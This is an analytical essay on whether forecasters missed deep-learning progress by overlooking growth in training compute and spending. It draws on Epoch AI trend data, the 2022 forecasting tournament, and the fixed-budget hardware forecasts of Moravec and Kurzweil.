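# Did forecasters miss deep-learning progress because they overlooked the growth of training compute and investment?

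## What the question is and the quantities it turns on

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute collected predictions from 169 people about artificial intelligence, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. About half were experts on such dangers, and the rest were superforecasters, generalists who had been highly accurate in past forecasting tournaments. One question asked when an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for secondary-school students. AI systems reached gold level in July 2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters had given this outcome a probability of 2.3%, and domain experts 8.6%.

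The participants also underestimated progress on three tests of language models. But they overestimated progress in green technology, where hydrogen made with renewable electricity stayed more expensive than they forecast and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured far less. General caution about new technology therefore does not explain why they underestimated progress in AI.

One possible explanation is compute neglect, the hypothesis that forecasters missed AI progress because they ignored or underestimated the growth of training compute. Since about 2010, developers have increased the compute used to train leading models four- to fivefold each year, mostly by spending more money. Someone who expected hardware to improve at its familiar pace and did not consider budgets would have expected much weaker systems by 2025. We cannot tell from the Olympiad forecast whether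 the hypothesis is right, because the figure is only a probability and does not include what the forecaster believed about computing budgets.

### Training compute, dollars and FLOP per dollar

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. The training compute of a model is the total number of FLOP that its developer spent in training it. The computing that the finished model needs each time someone uses it is a separate matter and does not count. Two quantities fix the total:

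training compute (FLOP) = dollars spent on the run × FLOP per dollar

The dollars cancel, so the equation is true by definition. It is useful because different people control the two terms on the right. Chip designers and manufacturers largely determine price-performance (FLOP per dollar), and the developer decides how much to spend.

Growth rates multiply in the same way. *Trends in AI*, a set of running estimates from the research group Epoch AI, finds that training costs grow by a factor of 3.5 a year and chip performance per dollar by a factor of 1.49. The product is 5.2, close to the measured growth factor of 5 a year in training compute for frontier language models (those among the largest of their date). The close fit is partly luck, because the chip figure starts in 2023 and the compute figure in 2020. Even so, spending clearly supplied most of the growth, about three quarters when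 measured in orders of magnitude (OOM, factors of ten).

The dollars spent on a training run depend on how the cost is calculated. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated that the hardware used to train GPT-4 cost OpenAI $800 million to buy. Because the run used up only part of the hardware's useful life, they counted only the value the hardware lost during training, assuming a loss of about 28% a year, and added the electricity. That came to $40 million. Using cloud-rental prices instead gives figures about twice as large on average. By all three methods, costs grew 2.4 or 2.5 times a year from 2016 to 2023 (Epoch AI's 3.5 is a later figure). The choice of method therefore matters little when comparing growth rates, but it matters more when comparing a forecast in dollars with an actual cost.

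A developer can also spend more by training for longer on the same number of chips. Training compute equals the number of chips times the speed of each times the duration of the run, and Epoch AI has used this breakdown to find the sources of its growth. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the hardware cost of leading AI supercomputers grew 1.9 times a year between 2019 and 2025. Training cost grew faster, partly because the length of training runs grew 1.4 times a year. Tracking only the price of the biggest machines would therefore have missed some of the growth in training spending.

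### Moore's law

In its original form, Moore's law is that the density of transistors on a chip doubles roughly every two years. People often simplify this to computing performance doubling every two years, as Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) note in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*. A still looser version is about the price of computing. None of these versions includes how much hardware a buyer will pay for.

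For a long time that omission did little harm. Sevilla and colleagues collected data on 123 milestone systems going back to 1952 and found that training compute doubled about every 20 months until 2010, close to Moore's law, and about every six months afterwards. In 2010, nearly sixty years of data supported using Moore's law to forecast AI training compute, though the data covered only 19 systems.

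Over ten years, compute that doubles every two years grows by a factor of 2⁵, or 32, while compute that grows fivefold every year grows by 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million. The second factor is roughly 305,000 times the first, a gap of about 5.5 OOM. If price-performance had followed Moore's law over those years, spending would have had to grow by that factor of 305,000, so a developer who paid $1,000 for a run at the start would be paying about $305 million at the end.

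### Three mistakes under one name

A forecaster can underestimate compute by holding the budget fixed, using the wrong trend for hardware prices, or expecting spending to grow slowly. The table shows how large each error would be, assuming that compute grows fivefold a year and that price-performance grows 1.49-fold a year, which is Epoch AI's figure. Together these imply that spending grows about 3.4-fold a year. The slower rates in the table are illustrations, not anyone's actual forecast.

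| Assumption | FLOP per dollar after ten years | Spending after ten years | Training compute after ten years | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both trends right | 54× | 181,000× | 9.8 million× | none |
| Budget held fixed | 54× | 1× | 54× | 5.3 OOM |
| FLOP per dollar doubles only every four years | 5.7× | 181,000× | 1.0 million× | 1.0 OOM |
| Spending doubles only every year | 54× | 1,000× | 55,000× | 2.2 OOM |

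Holding the budget fixed means asking when some constant sum will buy enough hardware and reading the date off a price trend. The futurist Ray Kurzweil's best-known forecast, which Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* describes, is close to this type. In 1999 he put the brain's computing power at around 10¹⁶ operations per second and used Moore's law to place human-level AI in 2029. More careful work on chip prices would not have repaired such a method, because it leaves out rising spending altogether. (The date itself does not look especially late today. An error about budgets can cancel against an error about how much computing the task needs.)

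In the table, getting the price trend wrong matters less, and part of an apparent error can come from a difference in definitions. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares forecasts from the 2022 tournament, known as the XPT, with those of Ajeya Cotra, who had published an influential model of when the compute for very advanced AI would become affordable. Cotra expected far more FLOP per dollar than the superforecasters did. Most of the disagreement arises because the tournament question used a chip's retail price, while Cotra assumed that large companies pay two or three times less.

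The remaining mistake, which is the hardest to judge, is to include willingness to spend (the most a developer would pay for one training run in a given year) but have it grow too slowly. Hadshar reports that many participants in the tournament estimated the current cost of the largest run and then applied a modest multiplier. The multiplier was a judgement about how companies would behave and could have been reasonable on the evidence of the time, whereas a fixed budget is a gap in the method that any reader can spot. The shortfalls add up, so a forecaster who assumes both slow chip progress and slow spending growth ends up 3.2 OOM short at the rates in the table.

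### Algorithmic progress and effective compute

FLOP counts don't measure how efficiently a developer uses compute. Algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated it from more than 200 evaluations of language models between 2012 and 2023. Its median estimate was that the compute needed halved every 8.4 months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. That is a 2.7-fold gain per year, well ahead of Moore's law.

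To get there they started from a scaling law, a fitted formula that links a model's prediction error to its size and its training data:

L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

L is the error, N the number of adjustable parameters in the model and D the amount of training data. E is the error that no amount of scaling removes, and the other letters are constants. Ho and colleagues then supposed that better methods make a model behave as if it were larger and had seen more data. After t years of progress, N counts as N·exp(at) and D as D·exp(bt), where a and b are rates that the data determine. Training compute C is about 6ND, so putting in the enlarged values gives

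effective compute ≈ 6 × N·exp(at) × D·exp(bt) = C × exp((a + b)t)

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress since a base year. It combines the effects of better algorithms and more compute on a single scale. Ho and colleagues found that, on this scale, the increase in compute had contributed more to performance than better algorithms had.

The measure covers only the first and largest phase of training, so it leaves out later refinements such as teaching a model to reason step by step. It also assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, which seems to be false for some of the most important methods. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cites a comparison from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), in which the transformer, the network design behind current language models,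 had a 6.3-fold advantage over the older LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and a 26-fold advantage at 3 × 10¹⁶. If that pattern holds for much larger runs, which the experiments did not reach, then some of what researchers count as algorithmic progress appeared only because budgets grew. A forecaster who overlooked the growth in budgets would have missed that part of the algorithmic progress too.

### Four positions

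The neglect view is that forecasters could have seen spending rise but either did not look or expected the rise to gradually end. Its best evidence is from the 2022 tournament, where the median superforecaster expected the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million. GPT-4, released by OpenAI in March 2023, had already cost more than that, even by Cottier and colleagues' estimate of $40 million.

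On the private-plans view, nobody outside the companies could have known how much they would spend, because budgets for future training runs were confidential. Cottier and colleagues remark that until recently the public had few concrete estimates even of past costs. Progress also attracted money, so forecasting spending required forecasting progress first. Well-informed people still underestimated the money involved in later years. In a survey described in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median respondent expected three leading AI companies to have combined annualized revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

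The algorithms view is that the better forecasters got spending about right but underestimated algorithmic progress. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra's 2020 model and Tom Davidson's 2023 extension of it were close on spending and FLOP per dollar, but assumed algorithmic gains of 30% a year when the true figure was nearer 200%. That article draws on John Crox's review of Davidson's model, *Takeoff speeds update* (2025), which estimates that effective compute grew about 12-fold a year, while the model assumed 2.5-fold.

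The weak-link view is that correct compute figures would still not have produced correct forecasts of what AI can do. Hadshar put the superforecasters' own numbers into Cotra's model and got roughly a 35% chance by 2070 of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. When the organizers asked the superforecasters directly, defining transformative AI by world output growing over 15% in a year, the median answer was 3.75%. Their compute figures were therefore not the only thing holding their forecasts down. Models also vary in how well they perform for a given amount of training compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that GPT-5, which came out about a month after its competitor Grok 4, performed about as well with around a fifth of the training compute.

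More than one of these explanations can be true, of different forecasters or in different years, but evidence can distinguish between any two of them. To decide between neglect and private plans, one would check what outsiders could have read at the time. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, published a steep trend in training compute in 2018, so past growth was public, though future budgets were not. Neglect implies that the spending figures forecasters wrote down were far too low, while the algorithms view implies that they were roughly right. To decide between neglect and the weak link, one would rerun an old forecast with the true compute figures and see whether it predicts what happened.

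The private-plans view is weakened if any outsider forecast spending well from public sources, as Cotra and Davidson did according to the algorithms view. To choose between the private-plans view and the weak-link view, we can compare insiders' forecasts with everyone else's. People who knew the budgets should have predicted capabilities markedly better if secrecy was the obstacle, but not much better if compute is a poor guide to capability. We can distinguish the algorithms view from the weak-link view only when a forecaster has the right figures for both compute and algorithms. The capability forecast should then be right under the algorithms view but still miss under the weak-link view.

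## How fast training compute and spending grew, 2010 to 2026

In 2012 a team at the University of Toronto trained AlexNet, a network that recognizes images, with about 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a language model xAI released in July 2025, took 5.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Training compute therefore grew about a billionfold in less than thirteen years, or by an average factor of 5.1 per year. The pace varied a good deal, as the table shows for five systems from the same list.

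| System | Date | Training compute (FLOP) | Growth per year since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | September 2012 | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ | |
| GNMT, Google's translation system | September 2016 | 6.6 × 10²¹ | 11× |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 2.9× |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 4.5× |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 3.9× |

Each of these systems except AlexNet was the largest in the list when it came out. Someone measuring growth in 2016 would have found it almost four times as fast as it was from 2016 to 2020.

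### How researchers estimate training compute

Developers often don't publish a FLOP total, so others have to estimate it. OpenAI's analysis *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, first posted in 2018, used two methods and checked them against each other where possible.

One method counts operations. AlexNet trained on 1.2 million images, seeing each 90 times, and passing one image through the network takes 0.75 billion steps, each an addition and a multiplication. Multiplying by two to count both operations, and by three because training also runs backward through the network to adjust it, gives just under 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The other method uses training time and hardware speed. AlexNet trained for five or six days on two graphics chips, each with a peak speed of 1.58 × 10¹² operations per second, and OpenAI assumed that the chips reached a third of that peak. This also gives about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. OpenAI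 aimed for estimates accurate to within a factor of two or three.

Epoch AI similarly takes a model's training compute from the developer's publication where possible, and otherwise estimates it from the model's architecture and training data, or from the hardware and the length of the run. These inputs are also uncertain when a company discloses little, so Epoch AI labels a record "Confident" if it should be accurate within a factor of 3, "Likely" within a factor of 10, and "Speculative" within a factor of 30.

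Errors like these matter little over a long period. If the Grok 4 estimate were wrong by a factor of three in either direction, average growth since AlexNet would still be between 4.7 and 5.5 times a year. But GPT-4 and Grok 4 are only 2.3 years apart, so the same error would put growth between them at 2.4 to 6.3 times a year. We can therefore be fairly sure of the long trend, but much less sure whether growth has sped up or slowed recently.

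Some disagreements are much larger. OpenAI's figures imply that training AlphaGo Zero, the Go-playing program DeepMind published in 2017, took about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP. Epoch AI now lists 6.5 × 10²⁰, about 200 times less. The gap may come from whether an estimate counts the simulated games that produced the training data, which Epoch AI says used most of the compute. This matters because the most famous estimate of compute growth ends with AlphaGo Zero.

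The choice of systems also affects the trend. Epoch AI fitted its long-run trend to 428 models that were highly cited, technically advanced, historically important or widely used, and that had a date and a compute estimate. Sevilla and colleagues acknowledge that a collection like theirs underrepresents commercial systems whose developers publish little. This problem is growing because companies now build the largest models.

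### The 3.4-month doubling

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), by Amodei and Hernandez, found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, which is 11.5-fold growth a year (2^(12/3.4)). The total increase was more than 300,000-fold, whereas doubling every two years would have given sevenfold growth over the same period.

In its 2018 post, OpenAI attributed some of the growth in training compute to better chips, but most of it to researchers who found ways to use more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them. The largest runs used hardware that cost only single-digit millions of dollars to buy, while the world spent about $1 trillion a year on hardware. OpenAI concluded that it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would stop in the short term. Anyone who read the post in 2018 knew that budgets were growing and that better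 chips explained only part of the increase in compute.

People interested in AI timelines noticed quickly. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018) summarized the finding a day later. In July, Carey (2018) argued that experiments growing this fast would soon become unaffordable. A rough calculation supports him. If FLOP per dollar rose 1.35-fold a year, as Epoch AI has estimated, hardware costs would have had to grow 8.5-fold a year to sustain the trend with runs of the same length. A cost of $5 million would have passed $1 trillion in under six years. *On AI and Compute*, a reply to Carey and another sceptic, accepted that the trend would soon stop but asked whether training compute might have overtaken the brain's by then.

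Growth in training compute slowed well before funding ran out. Alex Lyzhov added newer systems to OpenAI's data in 2021 and found that GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, had used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero in 2017. He put the doubling time between 2018 and 2020 at more than two years, over seven times the 3.4 months in another estimate published within three years of his.

Using a larger sample, Sevilla and colleagues found a doubling time of 3.7 months for the period from AlexNet to AlphaZero, a DeepMind game-playing program, so OpenAI's estimate for that period was about right. When they extended the fit to February 2022, the doubling time rose to 5.7 months.

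"Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning" proposes a third era, in addition to the slow growth before 2010 and the fast growth after it. From late 2015, beginning with AlphaGo, a separate group of very large systems used about 100 times as much training compute as the rest, and their compute doubled about every 10 months. On this account, OpenAI had combined the two groups, so the arrival of the very large systems looked like very fast growth.

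Sevilla and colleagues attributed the separate group to a sharp change in funding. They quoted rough estimates of $35 million for training AlphaGo Zero, $12 million for AlphaStar, which played the video game StarCraft II, and $4.6 million for GPT-3. They sorted the systems by eye before setting the numerical threshold, and said they were not confident in the distinction.

In 2024, Epoch AI used more data and a simpler definition of the frontier (the ten largest models at any date) and found a single trend that slowed around 2018. After that, training compute grew 4.2 times a year excluding two AlphaGo versions, or 3.3 times including them. Epoch AI suggested that early deep-learning experiments were small relative to the available hardware, so developers could scale up quickly until runs reached about 10²² FLOP. Beyond that, they needed large dedicated clusters. Epoch AI was not confident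 in this explanation, but if it is right, part of the growth OpenAI measured was a one-time catch-up with existing hardware.

### Current growth rates

| What grew | Period | Growth per year | 90% confidence interval | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute, notable models | 2010 to September 2025 | 4.7× | 4.3–5.2 | Epoch AI |
| Compute, ten largest models at each date | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3× | 4.9–5.7 | Epoch AI |
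| Compute, ten largest models at each date | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2× | 3.6–4.9 | Epoch AI |
| Compute, frontier language models | since 2020 | 5× | 4–6 | Epoch AI |
| Training cost, frontier models | 2016 to 2023 | 2.4× | 2.0–2.9 | Cottier and colleagues |
| Training cost, frontier models | November 2026 figure | 3.5× | | Epoch AI |

Epoch AI's headline estimate is that the training compute of notable models has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, slightly below the 4.7-fold in its published regression. Both figures are far below the 2018 estimate of 11.5-fold a year. Among all notable language models, Epoch AI measured faster growth of 9.5-fold a year between 2017 and 2024. These models started small and caught up with the largest game-playing and image systems around 2020.

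The cost figures are less settled. Cottier and colleagues found that training costs grew by a factor of 2.4 a year, or about 3 when they excluded Google's own chips, whose prices outsiders have to estimate. Extrapolating the slower rate from GPT-4's $40 million, they projected that a training run would cost a billion dollars by the start of 2027.

### Dollars, chips and time

Logarithms give a more exact figure for the share of the growth that came from spending. With compute growing 5-fold a year and cost 3.5-fold, FLOP per dollar must account for the remaining factor of 5/3.5, or about 1.43:

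ln 5 = ln 3.5 + ln 1.43
1.61 = 1.25 + 0.36

Spending therefore accounts for 78% (1.25/1.61) of the growth in compute, and price-performance for 22%. Spending's share is lower, but still the majority, at 61% if one combines Cottier and colleagues' 2.4-fold growth in cost with the 4.2-fold growth in frontier compute since 2018, though the two periods don't match exactly.

We can also divide the growth in compute by physical cause. Epoch AI found that since 2018 the number of chips in a frontier run has grown 1.69-fold a year, the length of the run 1.53-fold, and the speed of each chip 1.41-fold. (These factors multiply to about 3.6, below the 4.17-fold growth in compute measured directly, because many models lack data on one or more of them.) On a logarithmic scale, more chips supplied about two fifths of the growth, longer runs a third, and faster chips just over a quarter, so a forecaster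 who followed only chip speed would have missed almost three quarters of it. These shares don't map exactly onto dollars and price-performance, since a faster chip usually costs more.

### Signs of a slowdown after mid-2025

In July 2026, a year after its release, Grok 4 still had the largest training run known to Epoch AI. If the record had grown fivefold in that year, it would have reached about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

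OpenAI's flagship GPT-5 also seems to have used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, took 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Its list has no comparable direct estimate for GPT-5, but *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* put GPT-5's training compute at about a fifth of Grok 4's. If so, GPT-5 used about 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly half as much as GPT-4.5.

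The record cost of a training run has also risen more slowly than the trend. In *The price of the frontier*, which charts Epoch AI's data to July 2026, Poleg reports that the cost of the most expensive known run had grown roughly tenfold since GPT-4, or about 2 times a year. At 2.4 times a year it would have grown about 18-fold, and at 3.5 times a year about 65-fold.

The record includes only runs whose compute outsiders can estimate, so it is hard to tell whether the largest runs have stopped growing so fast or companies have stopped disclosing enough. The headline rate is also fitted to all the data since 2020, so it would be slow to reflect a change. Epoch AI still gave 5-fold growth on 5 November 2026, and none of the ten analyses it added to *Data Insights* between mid-September and 18 November revised that figure.

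There are physical reasons to expect slower growth too. The length of a run has an economic limit, because a developer that waits can start with better chips and algorithms. Suppose a run has to finish at time T and starts at time s, and that chips and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate g. For a fixed hardware budget,

effective compute ∝ exp(gs) × (T − s)

Starting later increases the first term and reduces the second. The product is largest when T − s = 1/g. Epoch AI uses 3-fold algorithmic progress and 1.35-fold hardware progress a year, so g = ln(3 × 1.35) = 1.40 and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. This simplified calculation matches Epoch AI's central estimate.

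If training runs keep getting 1.4 times longer each year, they will reach the limit around May 2027, with a confidence interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If run length then stopped growing and nothing else changed, growth in training compute would slow from 5-fold to about 3.6-fold a year. Developers could make up the difference by buying more chips, and Epoch AI thinks they could also add new chips during a run.

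But the supply of chips is growing more slowly than frontier training compute. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the installed total grows at about that rate and training runs keep getting longer, the compute used by a run with a constant share of the world's chips can grow 3.5-fold a year. For compute to grow fivefold a year, the largest run must use an increasing share of the chips.

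Even an accurate figure for the final training run omits much of what companies spend on developing a model. Cottier and colleagues estimate that experiments, failed attempts and later adjustments bring total compute to between 1.2 and 4 times that of the final run. A March 2026 Epoch AI article reports that final runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending. Budgets can therefore grow quickly even if the compute used for final runs stays flat.

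### What a forecaster could have read off the data

The table compares Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's training compute, 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with projections made from earlier dates. Each projection starts from the largest known run at that date and applies the growth rate that the public record then supported up to March 2023, when GPT-4 appeared. The starting points are Epoch AI's later estimates, except in 2018, where the table uses OpenAI's figures from the time.

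| Date | Starting point (FLOP) | Growth rate | Projection for March 2023 (FLOP) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2012 | 6.0 × 10¹⁷ | doubling every 21.3 months | 3.9 × 10¹⁹ | 5.7 OOM too low |
| End of 2016 | 6.6 × 10²¹ | doubling every 5.3 months | 1.7 × 10²⁶ | 0.9 OOM too high |
| May 2018 | 1.4 × 10²³ | doubling every 3.4 months | 7.9 × 10²⁸ | 3.6 OOM too high |
| June 2020, trend since 2010 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 3.2 to 6.9 times a year | 8 × 10²⁴ to 7 × 10²⁵ | 0.4 OOM too low to 0.5 OOM too high |
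| June 2020, recent record runs | 3.1 × 10²³ | doubling every 2 years | 8 × 10²³ | 1.4 OOM too low |

In 2012 forecasters had almost no sign that training compute would keep growing quickly, so those who missed the growth that followed did not neglect a known trend. The compute used in the largest training run in Epoch AI's list had grown elevenfold since September 2010, but that was less than two years of fast growth after decades in which compute had doubled about every 21 months.

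By the end of 2016, published papers contained the data that showed the fast trend, but nobody had yet compiled it as OpenAI did in 2018. The rate in the table comes from Sevilla and colleagues, who calculated it in 2022 from 20 systems published between 2010 and 2016. The 95% range for the doubling time is 3.9 to 8.5 months, which would put the projection between about 4 × 10²⁴ and 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. A diligent forecaster could have learned that training compute was growing much faster than Moore's law, but not how large the training runs of 2023 would be.

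From May 2018, ignorance of the trend is harder to excuse, but extrapolating its 3.4-month doubling from AlphaGo Zero would have given a projection almost 4,000 times too high. Moore's law, with a two-year doubling from the same starting point, would have been only 23 times too low. That comparison favours Moore's law because AlphaGo Zero used far more compute than other systems. If we start instead from the largest system that Epoch AI now lists for May 2018, an image network trained with 8.7 × 10²¹ FLOP, the two-year doubling is about 450 times too low and the 3.4-month doubling about 60 times too high. The best forecast lay between the two, and making it required judging how long companies would keep raising budgets.

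The data in 2020 supported forecasts of either continued rapid growth in training compute or a levelling off in spending. Epoch AI later calculated that, among models released before June 2020, training compute had grown 3.2-fold a year across all notable systems and 6.9-fold a year at the frontier. GPT-4's training compute falls between the projections from those two rates. But the most compute-intensive system of 2020 used barely more compute than that of 2017, and GPT-3 cost about an eighth as much to train as AlphaGo Zero, according to estimates that Sevilla and colleagues quote.

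Sevilla and colleagues published their results in February 2022, the year of the forecasting tournament. Even the ten-month doubling they found for the largest systems is equivalent to 2.3-fold growth a year, compared with 1.4-fold for a two-year doubling.

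## Forecasts that assumed a fixed budget

Before anyone compiled a record of training runs, two well-known forecasters of human-level AI estimated how much computing the human brain does and asked when a fixed sum of money would buy that much. Both stated their budgets, so we can check how assuming a fixed budget affected the dates they predicted.

### Moravec's estimate of the brain

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, started with the retina, because biologists understand it well and robot-vision programs do a similar job. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, counted about a million nerve fibres leaving the retina. Each signals an edge or a movement in one patch of the image, and the retina handles about ten images a second. A robot-vision program needs about 100 computer instructions for each detection. Matching the retina therefore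 takes

10⁶ detections × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 10⁹ instructions per second

or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so Moravec multiplied by 100,000 and got 100 million MIPS, which is 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

Moravec checked his estimate for the brain against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needed about 16,000 instructions per position, so it would have had to run at about 3 million MIPS to match Deep Blue, a thirtieth of the estimate for the brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But nobody had measured that fraction, and a brain estimate several times higher or lower would have seemed about as plausible. Anders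 Sandberg, who commented on the paper, instead counted signals between groups of cells in the cortex and got 10 billion MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's estimate.

Moravec had price data on 150 computers built since 1900. The computing power available at a given price had doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months in the late 1990s. According to *Power and Presence* (Moravec 1998), a personal computer in 1997 managed a little over 100 MIPS. To match a brain, it had to improve about a millionfold, or 20 doublings, which would take until 2017 at one doubling a year and until 2027 at one every 18 months. Moravec expected $1,000 machines with the power of a brain in the 2020s.

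### Why Moravec ruled out supercomputers

Moravec left supercomputers out of his forecast because he thought nobody would pay to use them for human-like AI. The best ones in 1998 cost tens of millions of dollars and ran at a few million MIPS, within a factor of a hundred of the brain, and he expected their successors ten years later to be more than powerful enough. But he asked why anyone would use such a scarce and expensive machine to build a single artificial human, since real people were plentiful and cheap. Physicists needed the supercomputers for simulations that nothing cheaper could run. In his view, a human-like machine would make economic sense only when it cost less than a human, which meant a "brain" costing about $1,000.

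The history of AI budgets supported Moravec. AI researchers used $10 million computers in the mid-1960s, $1 million machines in the 1970s and $100,000 machines in the early 1980s. By the 1990s many worked on personal computers costing a few thousand dollars. Hardware became cheaper about as fast as budgets shrank, so AI programs ran at about 1 MIPS for thirty years. Someone who extrapolated AI budgets in 1998 would have expected them to keep falling or, at best, to level off. We can't fairly call Moravec's $1,000 budget an oversight, because he considered larger sums and gave a reason for rejecting them.

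He had also watched his own dates move as he gave up on larger budgets. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, listed them.

| When he made the forecast | Operations per second needed | Who would pay | When the hardware would exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | A project on the scale of the Apollo moon programme, costing a few billion dollars | In about 10 years |
| End of the 1970s | not restated | A laboratory with a supercomputer | In about 20 years |
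| Mid-1980s | 10¹³ | The owner of a $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| Late 1990s | 10¹⁴ | The owner of a $1,000 computer | About 2030 |

Moravec (1978) shared the early optimism. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, he estimated that the standard computer in AI research was about a million times too slow, and thought the gap could be closed in ten years.

The forecast date is about 46 years later in the last row than in the first. We can roughly divide that delay between the budget and the brain estimate. Moravec's 1974 chart had the cost of transistors falling a hundredfold every decade, so a tenfold change in either one shifts the date by five years. The brain estimate rose a hundredfold, which adds 10 years. If "a few billion" means $3 billion, the budget fell by 6.5 factors of ten, which adds about 32 years. The budget therefore accounts for about three quarters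 of the 42 years this calculation explains.

Others challenged the $1,000 figure straight away. The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, asked whether AI would advance faster if funders dismissed most researchers and gave supercomputers to the rest. Moravec answered with a small model, which assumed that a researcher and a workstation each cost $100,000 a year, that the workstation runs at 100 MIPS in the first year, and that the price of computing halves every year. A thousand researchers with one workstation each would reach human-level AI in year 20. For the same money, ten researchers with a $10 million supercomputer each would have enough computing power in year 14. A machine a hundred times larger therefore brought the date forward by only six years, and Moravec doubted that ten people could do the necessary trial and error by then. He added that few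 uses would be worth the $10 million a year that each AI would cost.

David Villa, another contributor to the *Peer Commentary*, thought $20 million would be well spent just to prove that human-level AI was possible. He added that $30 or $40 million might buy something smarter than a human, which could then design cheaper and better successors. Moravec replied that it would take at least hundreds of millions of dollars, and that too few people believed the investment would pay off. He preferred to wait, because spending more brought "merely linear increases" in computing power, while waiting brought exponential ones.

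His estimate of the price was reasonable, given that the hardware used to train GPT-4 cost about $800 million to buy. He even expected a market for household robots to attract investment "dwarfing any government program". But he left that investment out of his calculation of the date.

### Kurzweil's $1,000 curve

Ray Kurzweil's *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) used the same method with a higher estimate of the brain's computing power. Kurzweil multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second in each connection to get 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, 200 times Moravec's figure. At one doubling a year, a factor of 200 should delay the date by almost eight years. Yet Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy this much computing around 2023, or around 2020 according to another passage of the essay.

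Two assumptions account for the early date. Kurzweil expected future machines to use circuits specialized for neural networks, which he thought would do each calculation at least 100 times more cheaply than an ordinary processor. He valued that at about six years. He also thought that the growth of price-performance was itself speeding up, and fitted this curve to twentieth-century computers:

calculations per second for $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

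The curve reaches 2 × 10¹⁶ late in 2023.

Kurzweil's model includes a term for total spending on computing, which grows exponentially. In the model, more spending produces more knowledge of how to build computers, so each dollar buys more computing power. But it has no term for a developer who buys a bigger machine. Spending therefore raises FLOP per dollar, while the budget for a machine stays at $1,000.

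Kurzweil's date for human-level AI, 2029, depends on more than this curve. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, his 2005 book predicts that by then a computer will pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell it from a human through conversation. He called sufficient hardware "necessary but not sufficient" and expected the software to come from reverse-engineering the brain, using scanning tools whose resolution he believed was doubling every year.

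In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil expected supercomputers to match the brain by 2010. If hardware had been the only constraint in his forecast, a developer with a supercomputer would have had human-level AI 19 years before 2029, the date he predicted. He expected even a $1,000 machine to match the brain six to nine years before that date. Assuming a larger budget would have changed his hardware dates, but it would have changed the 2029 forecast only if more computing also sped up software development. Kurzweil's forecast is therefore weaker evidence of compute neglect than Moravec's.

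### What a larger budget is worth in years

Katja Grace (2015), writing for AI Impacts, a research project on AI timelines, argued that Moravec's threshold was far too low. A machine that replaces a worker paid $50 an hour and runs day and night for three years does 26,280 hours of work, worth about $1.3 million, so somebody should build it by the time it costs around $1 million. Even at 40 hours a week, a $1,000 machine would cost $0.16 an hour and could earn several hundred times as much. Moravec's own test was that a machine must cost less than a human, and by that test a developer would have no reason to wait for the price to fall so far.

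A developer with more money can buy a given amount of computing earlier. The number of years gained is

years gained = doubling time of FLOP per dollar × log₂(larger budget ÷ smaller budget)

For a budget a thousand times larger, the logarithm is almost exactly 10, so the developer avoids waiting for ten price halvings. If prices halve every 18 months or two years, as in the usual versions of Moore's law, that wait would be 15 to 20 years. The last column in the table applies the same formula to the $800 million hardware for GPT-4.

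| Growth of FLOP per dollar | Years gained, $1,000 to $1 million | Years gained, $1,000 to $800 million |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every year (Moravec, late 1990s) | 10 | 20 |
| Tenfold every four years (Grace) | 12 | 24 |
| Doubles every 18 months | 15 | 29 |
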